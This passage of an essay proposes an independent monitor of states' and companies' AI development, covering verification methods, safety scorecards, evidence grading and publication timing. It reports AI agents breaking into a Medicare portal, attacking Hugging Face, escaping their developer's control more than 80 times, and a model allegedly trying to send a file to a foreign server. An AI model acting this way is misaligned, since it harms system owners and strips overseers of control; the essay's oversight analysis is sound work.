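| National intelligence | Nothing, but only governments can do it | In use |
| Information from insiders | No formal consent, but insiders need protection | Available, with unknown reliability |
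| Interviews with staff | Access to staff | Available, though staff can lie |
| Physical inspection | Access to data centres | Possible now |
| Power meters and network taps | Permission to install them | Needs research |
| Security features in chips | Permission, and trust in the chip's maker | Some exist, with doubtful security |

The third check could use power meters, which record how hard the chips worked in total. The developer declares its jobs, and inspectors re-run random pieces of them on chips they trust to confirm that the jobs are genuine. Suppose 100,000 chips were busy for 90 days, which is 9 million chip-days, and the declared jobs account for 7.5 million. The missing 1.5 million could have kept about 16,700 chips running on something else for the whole period. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems with this approach. A developer might write code and data designed to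 fool the re-run, and inspectors cannot yet predict precisely how much power a genuine job should draw.

States would also want to keep their models secret from the inspectors. Harack and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments, short codes that chips or network devices calculate from the data they handle. The code does not reveal the data, but it no longer matches if the developer later substitutes different data. The rival states would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where the developer would load its real data. Computers there would check the data against the code and run the inspectors' tests, and only the results would leave.

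Chips with the necessary security features already exist, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they would withstand a determined state. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. If the flaws lie in the chips themselves, the chips may have to be replaced, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices attached to existing equipment would avoid the need to replace chips. Harack and colleagues think a determined effort might produce these devices within months, though they acknowledge that the cost and time of installing them everywhere are unknown.

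They conclude overall that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious work. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find many of the ideal technical methods out of reach, but argue that physical inspections can often substitute for them. That would leave less for engineers to solve and more for diplomats to negotiate, since a government that distrusts a sealed power meter is unlikely to prefer a foreign inspector.

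None of this helps with a state that stays outside a treaty, but a company can give outsiders access without one. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. According to Inc. Russia, a business site, Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. The four groups will still see far more than any outside monitor, but only for as long as OpenAI allows it.

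### Scorecards for companies

Outside groups already grade AI companies. The broadest effort is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes twice a year. The summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven independent experts gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged them. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

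The evidence came from company documents, benchmark results, the press and a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai did, and xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition. Five companies also took part in the previous edition, out of eight, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

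The institute admits that it often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one. It also cannot check individual claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that described safeguards it did not have could therefore score higher than one that had them but did not disclose them.

Events in the summer of 2026 severely tested that assumption. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad evaluations and varied outside testing. Sixteen days after that cutoff, the agent broke into the Medicare portal. Most of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed date from May and June, so some had probably happened before the experts finished grading. The experts could not have known, because OpenAI did not know either. Their grade measured how much testing the company described and was weak evidence of whether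 its agents were under control.

The *Index* grades companies, and averaging those grades would not measure a state's conduct. The American companies' scores range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI, on a scale where an A is worth 4. It also leaves out governments' own military and intelligence projects. But the experts receive summaries of Chinese regulation, the EU's code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a monitor of states could start from that material.

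Continuity is another problem. Several of the earlier projects that the institute lists as influences have slowed or stopped. Zach Stein-Perlman last updated his AI Lab Watch site in September 2025, and the institute mentions no edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index after May 2024. A monitor of states would need more lasting support than one dedicated person or a brief period of academic interest can provide.

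### What to grade without a treaty

The Ban Monitor's editors started grading states before the TPNW entered into force, but they could already use its text as their standard. An AI monitor would have to choose its own, and a government can more easily dismiss a rule written by campaigners than one negotiated by other governments. Adopting a proposed compute limit would not solve this, because the proposals differ by a factor of a thousand and outside estimates of a single training run can vary by a factor of five.

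A safer starting point is conduct that governments or companies have already accepted somewhere, such as reporting serious incidents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support a law requiring such reports, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The monitor could ask every state with significant AI development the same short list of questions.

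| Question | Evidence that needs no consent | What the evidence would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers report serious incidents? | Laws, court cases, regulators' reports | Weak enforcement |
| Does the state warn other countries that its developers' systems have harmed? | Statements by victims, published correspondence | Private warnings |
| Can independent testers examine the strongest models before release? | Reports by developers and testers | Military and internal models |
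| Can insiders report dangers without being punished? | Laws, contracts, prosecutions | Informal pressure |
| How much AI computing does the country host, and who uses it? | Satellite images, permits, chip sales | What the chips are doing |

The monitor could answer each of the first four questions with "in line with the published standard", "not in line" or "unknown". "Compliant" would be the wrong word, since no state has promised anything. The monitor should answer the question about computing with a range and no verdict, because owning data centres breaks no rule.

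The choice of questions determines which country looks worse. KPBS notes that the White House agreement the large American companies signed is non-binding, so that agreement alone would not let the United States answer yes to the first question. China might do better on that question if its regulations impose a duty to report, but worse on protection for insiders. If the list favoured the country where the monitor has its office, even unintentionally, readers in the other country would reject it.

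### Grading the evidence

The monitor should follow fixed rules for its wording, because the landmine editors have often changed their terms. The events of 2026 suggest how a scale might work.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Established | The victim's account and the company's admission agree |
| An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal | Established | The company reported it and government staff confirmed the weakness |
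| The agent saw no patient records | Partly checked | OpenAI's claim; the agency found no evidence against it in its first review |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Reported admission | California describes the admission, but no full list is public |
| Anthropic's models breached no Australian government sites | Company's word only | Anthropic searched its own transcripts |

A finding of "no evidence" needs a number beside it, namely the chance that the monitor would have noticed if the thing had happened. Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that a state is hiding a large training run, and *d* the chance that the monitor would detect one. If the monitor finds nothing, the probability falls to

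*p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)*

Here *p* is the probability of a violation before a search, and *d* is the chance that the search would detect one. If *p* is 30 per cent and *d* is 90 per cent, finding nothing lowers the probability of a violation to about 4 per cent. If *d* is 20 per cent, the probability falls only to about 26 per cent, so the reader learns almost nothing from the search. Estimates of *d* would be rough, but they would still keep readers from mistaking a closed country's blank entry for a clean record.

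### Replies, money and insiders

Governments and companies should see a finding before publication and have a fixed time to answer, as the BioWeapons Monitor allowed. Twelve working days would be reasonable, since a news report quoted in the Australian emails gives that as OpenAI's own period for disclosing incidents that need a minor investigation. The monitor would print the reply in full, but governments and companies must not be able to block publication. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. A short delay can be justified, for example while a website is still open to attack, but not to save a minister from embarrassment.

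Independent funding would be harder to arrange. Both existing monitors rely on money from governments, but an AI monitor's main subjects would include the richest governments and companies in the world. If it took nothing from either, it would have to rely on foundations and individuals, and a foundation whose wealth consists of AI shares has much the same conflict of interest as a laboratory. The monitor could refuse to take more than a tenth of its budget from any one donor and publish the sums, which the landmine report does not do. Free model access and free computing should count as donations. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to outside evaluators, and a monitor could publish its own answers to the same questions.

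An independent AI monitor need not cost much at first. If it had the consultant hours that the Ban Monitor advertised and covered only the 20 states with the most AI development, it could spend 200 hours on each. Satellite images and legal advice would cost extra.

Insiders could report what satellites cannot detect, but they take the greatest risk. The first obstacle is often their employer. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, and the *AI Safety Index* describes Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but undermined by a non-disparagement agreement that the company enforces. Secrecy laws are a much greater danger. An engineer on a state project in China could be punished under the counter-espionage law, and an American with a security clearance could also go to prison.

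A monitor can do little to protect such people once a prosecutor has their names. It should therefore not ask for classified documents, should refer insiders to an independent lawyer before hearing details, and should keep no record that identifies them. A tip would serve as a lead, as the exile group's claim about Natanz did. The monitor would publish only what the open evidence supports, so some true stories would go unpublished, including those that leave no trace outside the building.

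Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but add that their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A government planning a secret project can make whistleblowing less likely by choosing a small, trusted team.

### How often to publish

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of task leading AI models can complete doubles about every four months. A public fact takes about eight months on average to appear in an annual report like the Monitor's, and task length would quadruple in that time. Over the longest delay, 14 months, it would grow about elevenfold. The *AI Safety Index* shortens the delay by publishing two editions a year, but an event on 4 June 2026, the day after it stopped collecting evidence, would still have taken about six months to appear, long enough for task length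 to almost triple.

The monitor could publish different kinds of finding at different speeds. It could record each incident in a public log within days, with a provisional grade. Estimates of computing capacity change more slowly and could come out every three months. Verdicts on states need replies and legal review, and one edition a year is probably enough, with updates in between if a law is passed or overturned. The log should keep withdrawn entries visible, with the date and reason for withdrawal, because a fast monitor will make more mistakes than a slow one and readers need to count them to judge its reliability.

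### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists about AI verification mostly mean verification that the monitored parties consent to. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the newsletter amodo, argues that verification could let the two countries pace automated AI development without naive trust, as it says verification did in nuclear arms control. A brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines verification as independently attesting to how developers train their systems, what those systems can do and whether proper safety testing took place.

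An outside monitor could not fully do any of those things, but it could prepare for them. Harack and colleagues consider unilateral methods crucial for catching incomplete declarations. For example, if a state joins a treaty in 2030 and declares 12 large data centres, a monitor that has mapped the country since 2027 can ask about any others it has found.

Sceptics can point to California, which had a subpoena, a power no monitor will have. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the state still complains of receiving "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If a prosecutor cannot get an answer from a company in the same state, a non-governmental group has little chance with a foreign ministry.

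A second worry is that counting incidents penalizes developers for being open. OpenAI looks worse than its rivals partly because it published a list, and Chinese laboratories, most of which did not answer a survey, might look safer still. Outside tests can correct this a little. The Vanguard USA also reports a claim by the Canadian developer Cohere that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a closed test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so a third party should repeat the experiment. The monitor would have to enter "unknown" for whatever Chinese or American developers keep to themselves, and a report with many such entries would struggle to attract attention and donors.

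The four groups now entering OpenAI may show how serious the problem is. If they report incidents that the company's own search missed, then even a developer with complete logs and 7,000 processors undercounts, and estimates of what outsiders miss would have to rise. If they find nothing new, OpenAI's count would look more reliable, provided the groups could examine the models and periods in which the incidents took place.
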